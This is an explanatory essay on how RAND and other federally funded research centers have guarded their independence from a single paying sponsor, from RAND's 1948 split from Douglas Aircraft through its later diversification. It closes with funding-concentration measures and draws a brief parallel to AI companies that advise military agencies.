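# How RAND and Other Federally Funded Research Centers Keep Independence from a Single Sponsor, and What This Offers AI Labs

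## Federally funded research centers and the pressures on them

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that meets a long-term need of a federal agency. A contractor runs the center, and the US government pays for most of its work. The contractor can be a university, a nonprofit or a for-profit company. The center's sponsor is the agency that funds it, oversees it and is responsible for how it is used. FFRDCs include Los Alamos National Laboratory, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, and Project AIR FORCE, a group within the RAND Corporation that writes studies for the Air Force.

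Sponsors pay these centers partly for candor. An agency about to spend billions on a satellite or a bomber needs a competent adviser who doesn't work for the manufacturer and will say if the design is bad. But the agency also pays the adviser, and it may not welcome bad news. The centers and their sponsors have tried to manage this conflict since the 1940s, with mixed results. Companies that build AI models now face a similar conflict, because they sell to military and intelligence agencies and also tell them what the models can do.

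### Why the government pays outsiders

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchasing, reserves FFRDCs for research needs that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, traces the idea to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists and many people thought its employment rules too rigid to attract them. Contractors escape many of the federal limits on pay and hiring, and that advantage remains. (Gallo counts Lincoln Laboratory, the air defense center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, among the wartime foundations. It dates from 1951, so Los Alamos and Oak Ridge are better examples.)

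Access to data, rather than flexible pay, partly explains why an agency would use an FFRDC instead of a consulting firm. An FFRDC can see government records and suppliers' confidential information that an ordinary contractor cannot. A manufacturer that shares its designs and cost figures needs some assurance that the recipient is not a competitor. In return for this access, the FAR requires a center to be free of organizational conflicts of interest, meaning other business that could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage in competition. Another reason is that an adviser who has worked with an agency for decades, as RAND has through Project AIR FORCE since 1946, knows it well enough to answer hard questions quickly.

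Industry has never much liked the arrangement, because federal law exempts FFRDC contracts from the usual requirement of open competition. Gallo cites a 2016 report by the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, which found that for-profit firms could now supply most of the technical services once available only from an FFRDC. The board still saw sound reasons to use the centers for work that involved conflicts of interest or competitors' secrets. In 2012 the Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade association, had gone further, arguing that a 2009 reform of weapons buying had produced plenty of engineering firms with no conflicts and skills at least equal to the centers'.

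The council's members would win the work if the centers lost it, so its opinion of how the two compare in skill should carry less weight. Still, if private firms can match the centers on talent, the case for an FFRDC rests mostly on trust, because suppliers and agencies can show it their secrets and it reaches its own conclusions. If a center shades its findings to please its sponsor, there is much less reason to have it.

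### Types and scale

As of February 2026, 12 agencies sponsored or co-sponsored the 41 FFRDCs. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 and the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) sponsors 10. In fiscal 2024 the federal government funded more than $31 billion of research at the centers. By Gallo's figures, that was 17% of all federally funded research and development, up from 5% in 1953.

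The government sorts the centers into three types. The spending column below adds up the amounts that Gallo lists for each center.

| Type | Centers | Federally funded research, fiscal 2024 | What they do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development laboratories | 26 | $27.1 billion | Develop and prototype new technology | Los Alamos, Lincoln Laboratory, Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
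| Systems engineering and integration centers | 5 | $3.3 billion | Specify, coordinate and check the parts of large systems that other firms build | The Aerospace Corporation's center, MITRE's National Security Engineering Center |
| Study and analysis centers | 10 | $0.9 billion | Analyze policy and strategy | Project AIR FORCE, Center for Naval Analyses |

The study and analysis centers, which produce only advice, account for less than 3% of the money. Project AIR FORCE spent about $48 million that year, which is little compared with the cost of the aircraft and missiles it studies. This is one reason a sponsor can afford to keep an adviser it sometimes finds irritating, and it also means the sponsor would save relatively little by getting rid of one.

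One organization can run several centers. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026), RAND operates four FFRDCs, one each for the Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security. MITRE operates six. So a center may get all its funding from one agency even though the organization that runs it does not.

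### How RAND left Douglas Aircraft

RAND began as a separate division of Douglas Aircraft, working under contract to the Army Air Forces, which also bought Douglas's airplanes. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces during World War II, wanted to keep civilian scientists working on air power after the war. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes an October 1945 planning meeting between Arnold, his consultant Edward Bowles, the aircraft maker Donald Douglas and two of Douglas's engineers, Arthur Raymond and Franklin Collbohm. The resulting division, Project RAND, was operating by March 1946. Its first assignment, according to RAND's *Our History*, was to design a spaceship that could circle the Earth, and it had three weeks to do so. In less than two years, the division had more than 200 professionals, including engineers,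 economists and psychologists.

Douglas housed the people who advised the Air Force on which weapons to develop. But by 1948, Hounshell writes, its managers had decided that the project was hurting their chances of winning aircraft contracts, because of the apparent conflict of interest. Presumably, an officer who chose a Douglas bomber would have had to explain why the winning bidder also employed the Air Force's advisers, and could avoid this by choosing another company's bomber. Rival manufacturers would also have had good reason to keep their plans from a division of Douglas.

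RAND's staff had their own reasons for wanting to leave: they were uncomfortable in a company organized around products and thought of themselves as closer to a university. In *Early RAND*, a collection of alumni reminiscences (Digby 2001), Raymond recalled that Collbohm pressed for a separate organization through a series of discouraging meetings at the Pentagon, then became its head by default when he could not recruit anyone suitable from outside. These affectionate memories were set down decades later for a newsletter, but they match Hounshell's history on the motive for the split.

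The RAND Corporation was founded as an independent nonprofit on May 14, 1948. The Project RAND contract moved to it from Douglas on November 1, according to *RAND Corporation*, a short history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

As a new nonprofit, RAND had no shareholders and no longer had a parent company to pay its bills. The Ford Foundation provided an interest-free loan and guaranteed a private bank loan, which together gave RAND $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Ford Helps Privatize RAND*. With that backing, RAND could construct its own building in Santa Monica, which Hounshell thinks gave a fragile organization some permanence. The Roundtable adds that Ford enlarged the loan in 1952 so that RAND could diversify its research.

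Ford Foundation money allowed RAND to separate from Douglas Aircraft, but it did much less to free RAND from the Air Force, which remained its main source of funds until 1962.

### Independence from suppliers and from the sponsor

An adviser can be independent of suppliers, meaning it has no financial stake in the products or companies it advises on, or independent of its sponsor, meaning it can reach and report findings that the paying agency dislikes. An organization can have one kind of independence without the other, as RAND's first few years illustrate.

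While it was part of Douglas, Project RAND had considerable freedom from its sponsor, at least on paper. The contract called for "independent objective analyses", and Arnold let the researchers range widely. Two years was a short time to test that freedom, but nobody designed the project to promote the Air Force's views. It lacked independence from suppliers, however, because Douglas built aircraft for the Air Force.

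After the separation in 1948, RAND had no airplanes to sell and only one customer. Ed Barlow, who joined the electronics department that December, recalled in Digby's collection that Collbohm wanted RAND to have no other client and its people not to discuss their findings outside Air Force circles. Collbohm also held that the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study, and certainly not what to conclude. He believed exclusive loyalty earned the trust that made frank advice possible. That may well have been true of the generals he dealt with, but it left RAND's freedom dependent on their continued goodwill and on how much they thought they needed RAND.

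Many centers are still in a similar position, including three that don't build weapons. Project AIR FORCE, RAND's Arroyo Center for the Army and the Center for Naval Analyses each got all of their federal research money in fiscal 2025 from the Department of Defense (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, 2026).

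FFRDC status does not guarantee separation from industry either. A subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell runs Sandia National Laboratories, the largest center by spending. Gallo notes that the ban on using an FFRDC to compete for federal research contracts does not extend to the center's parent company.

Rules can do a lot to protect independence from suppliers, because the government can forbid an adviser to own shares or sell hardware, and an auditor can check. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that all five of the Pentagon's study and analysis centers had conflict-of-interest policies in line with the regulations. That finding is not evidence that analysts feel free to contradict the sponsor who pays them. Independence from the sponsor is harder to protect with rules, because the sponsor would have to enforce them.

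A large company with many customers can survive losing one agency's business, which gives it some room to be blunt, but it cannot give disinterested advice on whether to buy its own product. A commercial AI lab with a Pentagon contract is closer to Douglas Aircraft in 1946, which housed Project RAND while selling planes to the military, than to the independent nonprofit that RAND had become by 1949.

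### Five channels of pressure

A sponsor rarely needs to order an adviser to change a conclusion. It has less direct ways to apply pressure, and an adviser who is aware of them may change the conclusion without being asked.

- Money: the sponsor can shrink a center's budget or decline to renew its contract.
- Choice of questions: an agency can avoid an awkward answer by never commissioning the study. At the Department of Defense, the primary sponsor must approve all of a center's work before it goes on contract.
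- Access to secrets: much defense analysis is impossible without classified records and suppliers' data, and the government decides who may see them.
- Release of findings: a sponsor that controls publication can leave an unwelcome report in a drawer, where neither Congress nor a rival agency will find it.
- Staff careers: analysts who have spent ten years learning one agency's business have few other places to use the knowledge, and they know whose good opinion their next project depends on.

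Funding is the easiest pressure to measure. Federal agencies supplied 98.4% of the $31.8 billion that the centers spent on research in fiscal 2025. The total hardly changed from the year before, but spending fell by 36% at MITRE's systems engineering center for the Department of Homeland Security and by 27% at RAND's study center for the same department. The department had cut its total funding for FFRDCs by 22%, so there is no reason to read either fall as punishment for a report. But the figures show that a sponsor can take away a quarter or a third of a center's work within a year.

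Funding can also arrive in large, irregular amounts. *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon gave RAND's National Defense Research Institute, its center for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, a single task order worth $452.5 million. The institute spent $79 million on research in fiscal 2025, so the order equaled nearly six years of work at that rate. An organization waiting for a decision of that size has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the office that makes it.

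Congress limits the number of staff-years that the Pentagon's FFRDCs may work for the department each year, and defense officials told the Government Accountability Office in 2018 that demand ran well above the limit. A center with more customers than it can serve can risk displeasing one of them, provided the others do not report to the same person.

Financial pressure also reaches individuals, sometimes without any ill will. In 1960 Barlow told Collbohm that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something else, perhaps something more constructive. Collbohm said Barlow was free to do so, but there would be no money to pay him. Barlow left RAND soon afterwards.

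## RAND's right to choose its questions, and its clashes with the Air Force

The Project RAND contract gave some support to Collbohm's view that the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study. The service agreed to pay for a "continuing program of scientific study and research", as quoted by Hounshell, and did not specify which reports it would get in return. The subject was also broad. In March 1946 General Curtis LeMay, who ran research and development for the Army Air Forces, described it as intercontinental warfare "other than surface", Friedman reported in *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers* (1963), an article for *The Atlantic*. This included bombers, missiles and even satellites. Collbohm later told Congress that the planners had found no government procurement office suited to "buying brains rather than bolts and nuts".

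Under this arrangement, RAND could start its own research as well as respond to the Air Force, and it could turn down requests that did not suit its staff, according to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*. RAND has kept the freedom to start its own studies. Vick and Ashby wrote *Winning the Battle of the Airfields*, a review of seventy years of RAND's work on air bases, under a "continuing program of self-initiated research" funded by the Air Force contract.

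Collbohm used the freedom to refuse at least twice, turning down roles that would have made RAND bigger or more powerful. In the late 1940s, some members of the Senior Officers Board, which was reviewing the Air Force's weapons programs, wanted RAND's staff to stand in for them. According to Szalai (2014) in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, a dissertation on RAND's nuclear strategists, Collbohm said no because he thought the service's internal fights would cost RAND its independence. In the mid-1950s, senior officials sounded him out about having RAND direct the engineering of the intercontinental missile, and he refused again. The missile analyst Bruno Augenstein recalled in RAND's anniversary volume *Project AIR FORCE* (1996) that some colleagues thought Collbohm exaggerated the danger.

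The Air Force kept some control on paper. Friedman reports that the contract made RAND's work subject to formal approval by an advisory group of officers. An Air Force regulation also gave RAND two jobs that could conflict, providing "independent, objective advice" and helping the service form and carry out its plans. RAND's managers also set limits. Collbohm told Congress that new work should fit RAND's existing program, which was mainly for the Air Force. A researcher could ask which bomber to buy, or whether to buy missiles instead, but was less likely to ask how the United States might end its nuclear confrontation with the Soviet Union. Roger Hagan, a Harvard historian whom Friedman interviewed, complained that RAND had made no effort to answer that question.

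Even so, this freedom mattered, because an agency's description of its problem often contains the answer it wants. Edward Quade, a RAND analyst, compared the sponsor to a patient, saying that a good doctor listens to the symptoms but does not let the patient make the diagnosis.

### Paxson's cheap bombers

In 1947 Collbohm put Edwin Paxson, an applied mathematician, in charge of RAND's first large study of air strategy. Paxson's question was how best to deliver atomic bombs to the Soviet Union. In the final version of the problem, the team assumed a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed budget for buying and running a bomber force for four years. They had to find the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in an initial strike.

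The Air Force already had an answer in mind, the B-52, a large jet bomber then in early design. It wanted the plane for its range and speed, and because the Navy was questioning whether the Air Force deserved to be the main carrier of the atomic bomb. Budgets were tight until the Korean War, so a study that favored the B-52 would have been very useful to the Air Force.

Paxson called his method systems analysis. During the Second World War, operations researchers had mostly found better ways to use existing equipment. Paxson wanted to compare whole systems, including aircraft that nobody had built. His team estimated how each type of bomber would perform, how many would get past Soviet defenses, and how much damage the survivors would do. They then factored in costs and compared more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. The study was still classified when Szalai wrote, so he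 pieced together its contents from Air Force records, interviews and earlier histories.

The team's preferred aircraft was a turboprop weighing 170,000 pounds and cruising at 400 knots. The B-52 weighed nearly twice as much and cost more. With a fixed budget, the Air Force could buy many more of the cheaper plane and send them over in groups of ten, giving the defenses too many targets to deal with. In an early briefing, Paxson acknowledged that this might mean "larger losses but a total greater number getting through to the job".

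RAND's managers expected trouble, and while the work was still under way, Collbohm assured officers that RAND would raise any finding that suggested a change in Air Force policy "within the family first". He and Paxson especially wanted to persuade LeMay, who by then led the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would have to fly the mission. They partly succeeded at a meeting in November 1949. LeMay was hostile at first but conceded that the service might do better with slow planes, provided it had "a hell of a lot of them" and they all carried radar countermeasures.

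But LeMay also questioned the engine costs and sent RAND back to the Air Materiel Command, which had supplied them. The command replied that its original figures were wrong, and its new ones removed much of the turboprop's price advantage. Collbohm and Paxson suspected that officers had changed the numbers to protect the jet. Szalai's source for their suspicion is an interview with a RAND colleague almost forty years later, so it is hard to know whether they were right. Although RAND could choose its question, it still depended on its sponsor for the data.

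The formal briefings in January 1950 went badly. Collbohm described LeMay's reaction to the final report as "intuitive disbelief". Quade, Paxson's deputy, recalled that the Air Force liked everything about the study except the answer. His account is flattering to the analysts and omits how good some of the objections were.

Hounshell calls the study a debacle built on highly flawed assumptions, and I find it hard to disagree about the most important one. Paxson's team counted the damage from a single strike, whereas the Air Force planned a series of raids. So their model valued a bomber that came home no more than one shot down after dropping its bomb.

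To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the same money buys either 100 cheap bombers or 50 expensive ones. On each raid, defenses shoot down half of the cheap bombers but only a tenth of the expensive ones before they reach a target. On the first raid, 50 cheap bombers get through, compared with 45 expensive ones. But if the survivors fly a second and a third raid, the cheap fleet delivers about 88 bomb loads in all and the expensive fleet about 122. The cheap fleet also loses 50 crews on the first raid, while the expensive fleet loses five.

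The other serious objection was that Paxson's model put no value on the lives of pilots. Many of the officers in the room had flown in the last war. Reviewers at the Air University, the Air Force's own college, wrote that "people are not expendable like machines." The team had also left out the hydrogen bomb, although RAND knew about the program.

Hounshell's criticism that the analysts ignored how little fissile material the country had looks too strong. The problem statement that Szalai quotes from an Air Force memorandum of April 1950 begins with a fixed amount of the material, though RAND may have assumed more than there was. The same memorandum called the conclusion valid within its assumptions and blamed the Air Force, which had supplied them, for their inadequacy.

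By June 1950 the Senior Officers Board had lost interest. In September RAND issued a follow-up that extended the analysis to several strikes. To avoid angering the Air Force further, its analysts listed three possible systems, two of them using jets, without recommending one. The Air Force chose a jet. RAND had been free to ask the question and reach an unwelcome answer, but its own staff then softened it.

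### Wohlstetter's bases

When a second broad study, on air defense, also disappointed RAND's managers, they gave up on a general science of air war and turned to narrower problems. One came from the Air Force itself, which asked in 1951 for help choosing sites for new overseas bomber bases. The early jet bombers could not reach their targets from the United States, so many had to operate from bases near the Soviet Union.

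The officers who made the request expected a list of good locations. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, noticed they were assuming that American bombers would get enough warning of a Soviet attack to take off first. He asked instead which arrangement of bases would leave enough bombers to strike back after a surprise attack. Bases close to the Soviet Union then looked much worse, because Soviet bombers could easily reach them too.

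Wohlstetter's team visited Strategic Air Command bases to learn how they worked and brought in engineers to design protection for the aircraft. The team concluded that the Air Force could not count on getting its bombers into the air if the Soviet Union struck first. It said the Air Force should keep more bombers at home or well back from the Soviet border, rely more on refueling, and protect essential facilities against atomic blast. This became a large line of research at RAND, with Vick and Ashby counting more than 50 reports between 1951 and 1959 on how well bases and strategic forces would survive a nuclear attack.

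Many in the Air Force disliked the proposal, which meant abandoning or hardening a lot of overseas bases. Carl Builder, a later RAND analyst, wrote in RAND's anniversary volume that pressing the case so aggressively didn't make the researchers any more popular. They took it through an ad hoc Air Force committee to the Air Force Council, a group of senior officers, and continued to press it after that.

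Accounts differ on how far they succeeded. Invention & Technology credits Wohlstetter with making aerial refueling routine and changing the direction of strategic policy. James Digby, who spent 40 years at RAND, remembered that the Air Force resisted the recommendations at first and heeded them around 1960, when it moved the Atlas missile from above-ground launchers into protected silos. Digby's version is probably more accurate, because he had good reason to claim a quick victory for his colleagues and didn't. Even so, Hounshell thinks that no other RAND systems study had as much effect on Air Force policy before 1962.

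Wohlstetter probably fared better than Paxson partly because his findings threatened the Air Force less. An officer could accept that bombers were vulnerable and still want the B-52, and their vulnerability strengthened the case for long-range aircraft. Wohlstetter also had better evidence on the most important point, whether the planes would survive on the ground. The loose contract helped him too. If the Air Force had ordered a ranked list of sites by a certain date, a team that came back with a different question would have failed to meet the contract.

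### The 1958 study and the years of strain

Ed Barlow, who had run the air defense study, led another large project in 1958, the Strategic Offensive Forces study, on the future of the Air Force's nuclear striking power. His team took its recommendations to General Thomas White, the chief of staff. William Kaufmann later expanded his part of the work into a briefing on counterforce, the policy of aiming at an enemy's military forces rather than its cities.

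The historian David Jardini, in his 1996 dissertation on RAND, treats the study as the turning point in its relations with the Air Force. Digby lists the study among RAND's important contributions and mentions no quarrel over it. He connects the strain with the next few years, when former RAND analysts were helping the Secretary of Defense judge the services' proposals. Both accounts could be right if the study damaged the relationship and politics then made it much worse. But Digby was writing in an anniversary volume, where a quarrel might well be left out, so his silence is weak evidence that the study didn't cause one.

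The same volume does describe other cases in which RAND chose its own approach but officials delayed unwelcome results. In the late 1950s, when most planners thought only about all-out war, a RAND team wrote a scenario for a limited nuclear war in Iran. The Air Staff delayed the team's reports, but they eventually came out. Another team questioned NATO's "tripwire" strategy, under which a small force in Europe would mainly serve to trigger a nuclear response. Its members were stranded in Paris for a week before NATO's supreme commander reluctantly let them present their results.

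Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, brought several RAND people into the Pentagon, among them the economists Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven. They compared weapons by cost and effectiveness, using methods that RAND had developed with Air Force money. McNamara used such comparisons to cancel the Skybolt missile and end the RS-70 bomber program, both of which the Air Force wanted.

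Friedman writes that the Air Force, which was supplying more than 80% of RAND's income, then threatened to cut RAND's funds when the contract came up for renewal. Some staff wanted to look for other sponsors, while RAND's managers promised to restrain the more independent critics of the Air Force. Lawrence Henderson, the vice president in Washington, told Friedman that he sympathized with officers who complained about researchers going around them to the Secretary. He said RAND watched to see that its people did not do too much consulting at the Defense Department. Some researchers resigned.

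Part of this account comes from a Defense Department official who had left RAND and may have taken the critics' side. But Henderson defended the policy under his own name. At the very least, RAND's managers were willing to keep the sponsor happy by making some of their researchers less troublesome.

### Collbohm's threat to close RAND

Yet in the spring of 1962 the same managers refused to concede anything to the Air Force. Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on defense consultants, and its Secretary, Eugene Zuckert, tried to comply by reining in RAND. Collbohm replied that RAND would close immediately if it did not get what it wanted.

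Zuckert sent his deputy, Max Golden, to find a compromise. On April 28 Golden reported that he had listened to Collbohm for over an hour. He had told Collbohm that his dedication was overwhelming and that the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not allow itself "the callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest". Golden said he had therefore agreed, "with a gun at our head", to continue on the old terms.

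Hounshell's account rests on Golden's memorandum. Golden was explaining to his boss why he had just lost a negotiation, so he had some reason to make Collbohm sound impossible to deal with. But he had no obvious reason to invent the loss, because it reflected poorly on him.

The threat was strange because closing would have hurt RAND more than anyone. It could work only if Golden believed Collbohm would carry it out and the Air Force preferred the old terms to having no RAND at all.

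Collbohm's record made the first of these easier to believe. He had already turned down work that would have expanded RAND, and as a nonprofit, RAND had no shareholders to replace a president who destroyed their investment. Many of his researchers also thought they were helping to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, and Hounshell writes that they became more fiercely independent as this conviction grew. Collbohm could plausibly claim that they would not want to work for a less independent organization.

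The Air Force would have had great difficulty finding a substitute for RAND. By 1963 RAND employed nearly 1,100 people, about 730 of them researchers and most of those with doctorates. They had spent years learning about the Air Force's bases, plans and secrets. The Army and Navy had set up their own research organizations by then, but those services were the Air Force's rivals. A new contractor could have hired clever people quickly enough, but it would have lacked RAND's sixteen years of experience with the Air Force.

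The Air Force also could not have counted on keeping RAND's staff if it changed the terms. RAND attracted academics partly by letting them publish unclassified work and keep their university connections, so the best known of them could find work elsewhere. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist, had left to start the Hudson Institute, and others had joined McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. If Zuckert had won, he might have ended up with the contract but without many of the people who made it valuable. Some would probably have gone to work for McNamara, whose office was already causing the Air Force trouble.

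RAND's analysts had contributed to in-flight refueling and the intercontinental missile, but the Air Force also benefited from RAND's reputation for independence. An Air Force spokesman told Friedman that RAND gave "prestige type support for favored Air Force proposals" when the service took them to the Defense Department and Congress. That support would have carried much less weight if RAND had been known to take orders.

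A comparison with 1950 supports this explanation. RAND already had much the same contractual freedoms when Paxson presented his bombers, but it was a young organization with few successes, and one member of an Air Force board said its staff would otherwise be assistant professors at small colleges. RAND responded to criticism by hedging its recommendation. Twelve years later it had a record that the Air Force valued, and its president could insist on those freedoms and refuse to bargain.

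Still, the confrontation was an easier test of RAND's independence than it might seem. Congress was pressing for cuts in spending on consultants in general, and Zuckert was not trying to suppress a particular report. Backing down was therefore easier for him than accepting, say, a public recommendation to cancel a bomber. Collbohm's victory was also for the corporation, and a researcher whose managers had promised to keep him quiet could only leave, since he had no power to threaten to close RAND.

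A threat to shut down, like Collbohm's, also weakens as the sponsor finds other ways to get the work done. RAND's part in missile development had already shrunk during the 1950s, as the Air Force built up its own research staff and hired another company to manage the missile program. If the Air Force had learned to do the rest of RAND's work equally well, Golden could have let Collbohm close RAND. By 1962 RAND was also working for the Secretary of Defense, and it soon looked harder for other funders. Their money gave it a way to survive a quarrel with the Air Force without threatening to shut down.

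## More than one sponsor: RAND's diversification since 1960

The Air Force supplied more than 80% of RAND's income in the early 1960s and about a tenth of it in fiscal 2025. RAND says it went from one client to thousands. It first diversified by working for the Secretary of Defense, the Air Force's superior, and the Air Force resisted this.

### From the Air Force to the Great Society

McNamara had hired some of RAND's best people and also wanted studies from those who had stayed. The Defense Department commissioned these studies through its International Security Affairs office, which handled relations with foreign governments, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which paid for long-range technical work.

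The Air Force reasonably objected that RAND's analysts saw its plans while officers were still arguing about them, and that RAND was now also advising the office that could reject those plans. Zuckert issued a directive to bring RAND under tighter control, and RAND kept its old terms only because Collbohm threatened to close it in 1962.

Those terms protected RAND's freedom within the Air Force contract, but RAND still depended on the contract. Collbohm had always preferred a single client, but the trustees came to disagree, and in 1965 they decided that RAND should enter social research. The timing was good because President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programs were putting a lot of federal money into health, housing and schools. That August, Johnson also told civilian agencies to adopt the budgeting methods that Hitch had taken from RAND to the Pentagon, so departments that had never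 compared programs by cost and effectiveness suddenly needed people who could do so.

The trustees wanted RAND to depend less on the Air Force, and they pushed Collbohm out even though he had stood up to it. Henry Rowen, an economist who had worked on Wohlstetter's study of bomber bases, became president in January 1967. He had since served under McNamara and at the Bureau of the Budget, which was spreading the new methods through the government, so he knew many of RAND's potential clients.

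Rowen led RAND until he resigned after the leak of the Pentagon Papers. By then RAND had started a graduate school and a large program of domestic research. One result of that research was the Health Insurance Experiment, which the Air Force would have had little reason to pay for. Researchers randomly assigned families to insurance plans that covered different shares of their medical bills. According to RAND, the study remains the only experiment on how such cost sharing affects people's use of care, the quality of that care and their health.

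The new work also let researchers change subjects without leaving RAND, so they had less reason to fear annoying a general. Ten years after Ed Barlow left, for example, RAND could have offered him a job on housing or hospitals.

### New York City as a client

RAND's most ambitious early work outside the federal government was for New York City. Mayor John Lindsay's administration hired RAND in January 1968 to study the police, the fire service, housing and health. In 1969 the city and RAND set up a separate nonprofit, the New York City-RAND Institute, to continue the work.

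The police were not keen on having outsiders examine them, and the police project soon ended. The Fire Department was more receptive. Alarms were rising much faster than its budget, and its chief, John O'Hagan, was interested in modern management.

Two of the Institute's analysts, Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, found a simple rule for how far a fire engine has to travel:

average distance = k × √(A / N)

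Here A is the area of the district, N is the number of fire companies free to respond, and k is a constant that depends mostly on the layout of the streets and fire stations. Because of the square root, distance rises slowly as the number of available companies falls. If a district goes from 100 available companies to 90, the average trip gets only about 5% longer. This appealed to a city short of money, which could also use the Institute's models to help identify the companies whose loss would matter least.

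From 1972 the city closed a number of fire companies, many in poor neighborhoods with frequent fires. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), blamed the closures for much of the destruction that followed, and blamed the models for making the closures look harmless. They argued that response time was a poor measure of the protection that crowded, aging buildings needed. In *The Fires* (2010), the journalist Joe Flood blamed O'Hagan and City Hall more than the analysts. By his account, O'Hagan sent results back when he disliked them, and the city spared some companies in neighborhoods with political influence.

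The damage from the closures is hard to measure because landlords were abandoning buildings in the same districts and arson was common. But if Flood is right, the Institute had much the same problem Paxson had with his bombers. The client could question the inputs until the answer suited it, and use only the answers it liked.

The Institute also drew opposition from the mayor's political rivals. Abraham Beame, the city comptroller, had lost the 1965 mayoral election to Lindsay, and he attacked the administration's spending on consultants. He saw the Institute as helping Lindsay, much as Air Force officers had worried that RAND was helping McNamara. Beame became mayor in 1974, and the Institute closed in 1975, during the city's fiscal crisis. The city was also laying off police officers and firefighters, so it might well have cut the Institute under any mayor.

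RAND could survive the loss because New York was one of its many clients, but the Institute existed to serve the city and could not. RAND had diversified partly by creating an organization almost as dependent on its sponsor as Project RAND had once been.

### Two measures of dependence

Economists measure how concentrated an industry is by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the squares. The same sum works for an organization's income:

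H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Each s is one sponsor's share of income, written as a fraction. An organization with a single sponsor scores 1, and one with ten equal sponsors scores 0.1. Squaring the shares gives large sponsors extra weight, which makes sense because they can do more damage by leaving.

A center that gets 90% of its income from one sponsor and 10% from another scores 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A center with three sponsors that supply 50%, 30% and 20% scores 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of equal sponsors that would produce the same score. That number is about 2.6 for the second center but only about 1.2 for the first, so the first center's funding is not much more diversified than if it had a single sponsor.

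This measure ignores savings. A center with a rich endowment can lose its main sponsor and take its time finding another, while one that lives from month to month may have to give in at once. A survival test captures this:

months of survival = reserves ÷ (monthly costs − monthly income that remains)

Suppose both centers earn and spend $10 million a month and have $30 million in reserve. If the first loses its 90% sponsor, it falls $9 million short each month and runs out of money in a little over three months. If the second loses its largest sponsor, it falls $5 million short each month and lasts six months, or 15 months if it loses only its smallest.

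These numbers affect bargaining even before a sponsor leaves, because an official who threatens to end a contract has more leverage over a center that would close by summer than over one that could operate for another 15 months.

The formulas measure only funding, but a sponsor that provides 10% of the funding may also control the classified records that the other 90% of the work depends on.

### RAND's income in fiscal 2025

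RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* put its total revenue at $555.7 million in the year to September 2025. RAND originally reported $514.1 million for the year before, then corrected this to $510.7 million, mainly because it had recorded some conditional contract and grant income too early.

Donations more than account for the growth in RAND's revenue. They nearly tripled, from $32.7 million to $96.7 million, while income from contracts and grants stayed at about $426 million and investment gains fell. Federal agencies supplied 92% of RAND's U.S. contract and grant revenue, up from 89%. Because that figure excludes donations and foreign work, it overstates the federal government's share of RAND's total funding.

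RAND's *Uniform Guidance Supplementary Financial Report* allows a better estimate because it lists each federal award. The table below groups the research awards by sponsor and shows them as shares of the $522.9 million that RAND received from contracts, grants and contributions, excluding investment returns. The shares are approximate because the list records spending on a cash basis and covers only grants and cost-reimbursement contracts.

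| Source | Fiscal 2025 | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense and Joint Chiefs | $85.1 million | 16% |
| Air Force | $54.7 million | 10% |
| Army | $45.6 million | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | $62.0 million | 12% |
| Homeland Security | $56.7 million | 11% |
| Other federal agencies | $18.1 million | 3% |
| Everyone else (the remainder) | $200.8 million | 38% |

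RAND's concentration score depends a great deal on who counts as a separate sponsor. If the three military sponsors are separate, the score is about 0.07. If the Defense Department is a single sponsor, with 35% of the income, the score doubles to about 0.15. If the whole federal government is one sponsor, it rises to about 0.38, the same as for the imaginary center with three sponsors. (These scores treat the nonfederal funders as too small and numerous to matter individually. A single donor of $35 million would add less than 0.005.)

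Some of RAND's contracts with universities also depend on federal money. About $21 million of the federal money reached RAND through other organizations, including Johns Hopkins and the University of Michigan. MITRE passed on $2.8 million from the agency that runs Medicare. A federal spending cut could end these payments too, even though they appear to come from separate clients.

### Several agencies under one president

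Federal agencies have different interests. Congress gives each its own budget, and they often quarrel, as McNamara and the Air Force did. An Air Force general who hates a RAND report cannot cancel RAND's diabetes research. The score of 0.07 is about right for judging RAND's protection against such a general.

It is too generous if the threat comes from above the individual sponsors. The Secretary of Defense can overrule all three of RAND's military sponsors, and the president can replace the head of every department in the table. A White House order can therefore affect most of RAND's federal clients in the same month.

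Suppose RAND had two sponsoring agencies, each with a 10% chance of dropping it in a given year. If they decide independently, RAND will lose both in about one year out of 100. If both follow the same instruction, it will lose both in one year out of ten, so having a second agency does not reduce its chance of losing all its sponsors.

Contract cancellations are a practical concern. Newhouse (2026), in *State Department's push to cancel hundreds of contracts left behind a trail*, reported that several government watchdogs had found costly errors as agencies carried out the administration's directives, including in the State Department's cancellations. The Government Accountability Office examined a round of cancellations at Homeland Security, one of RAND's main sponsors, in *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*.

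None of this means the administration was punishing anyone for a study. A center can lose several sponsors at once in a general drive to save money, and it still has to pay its staff.

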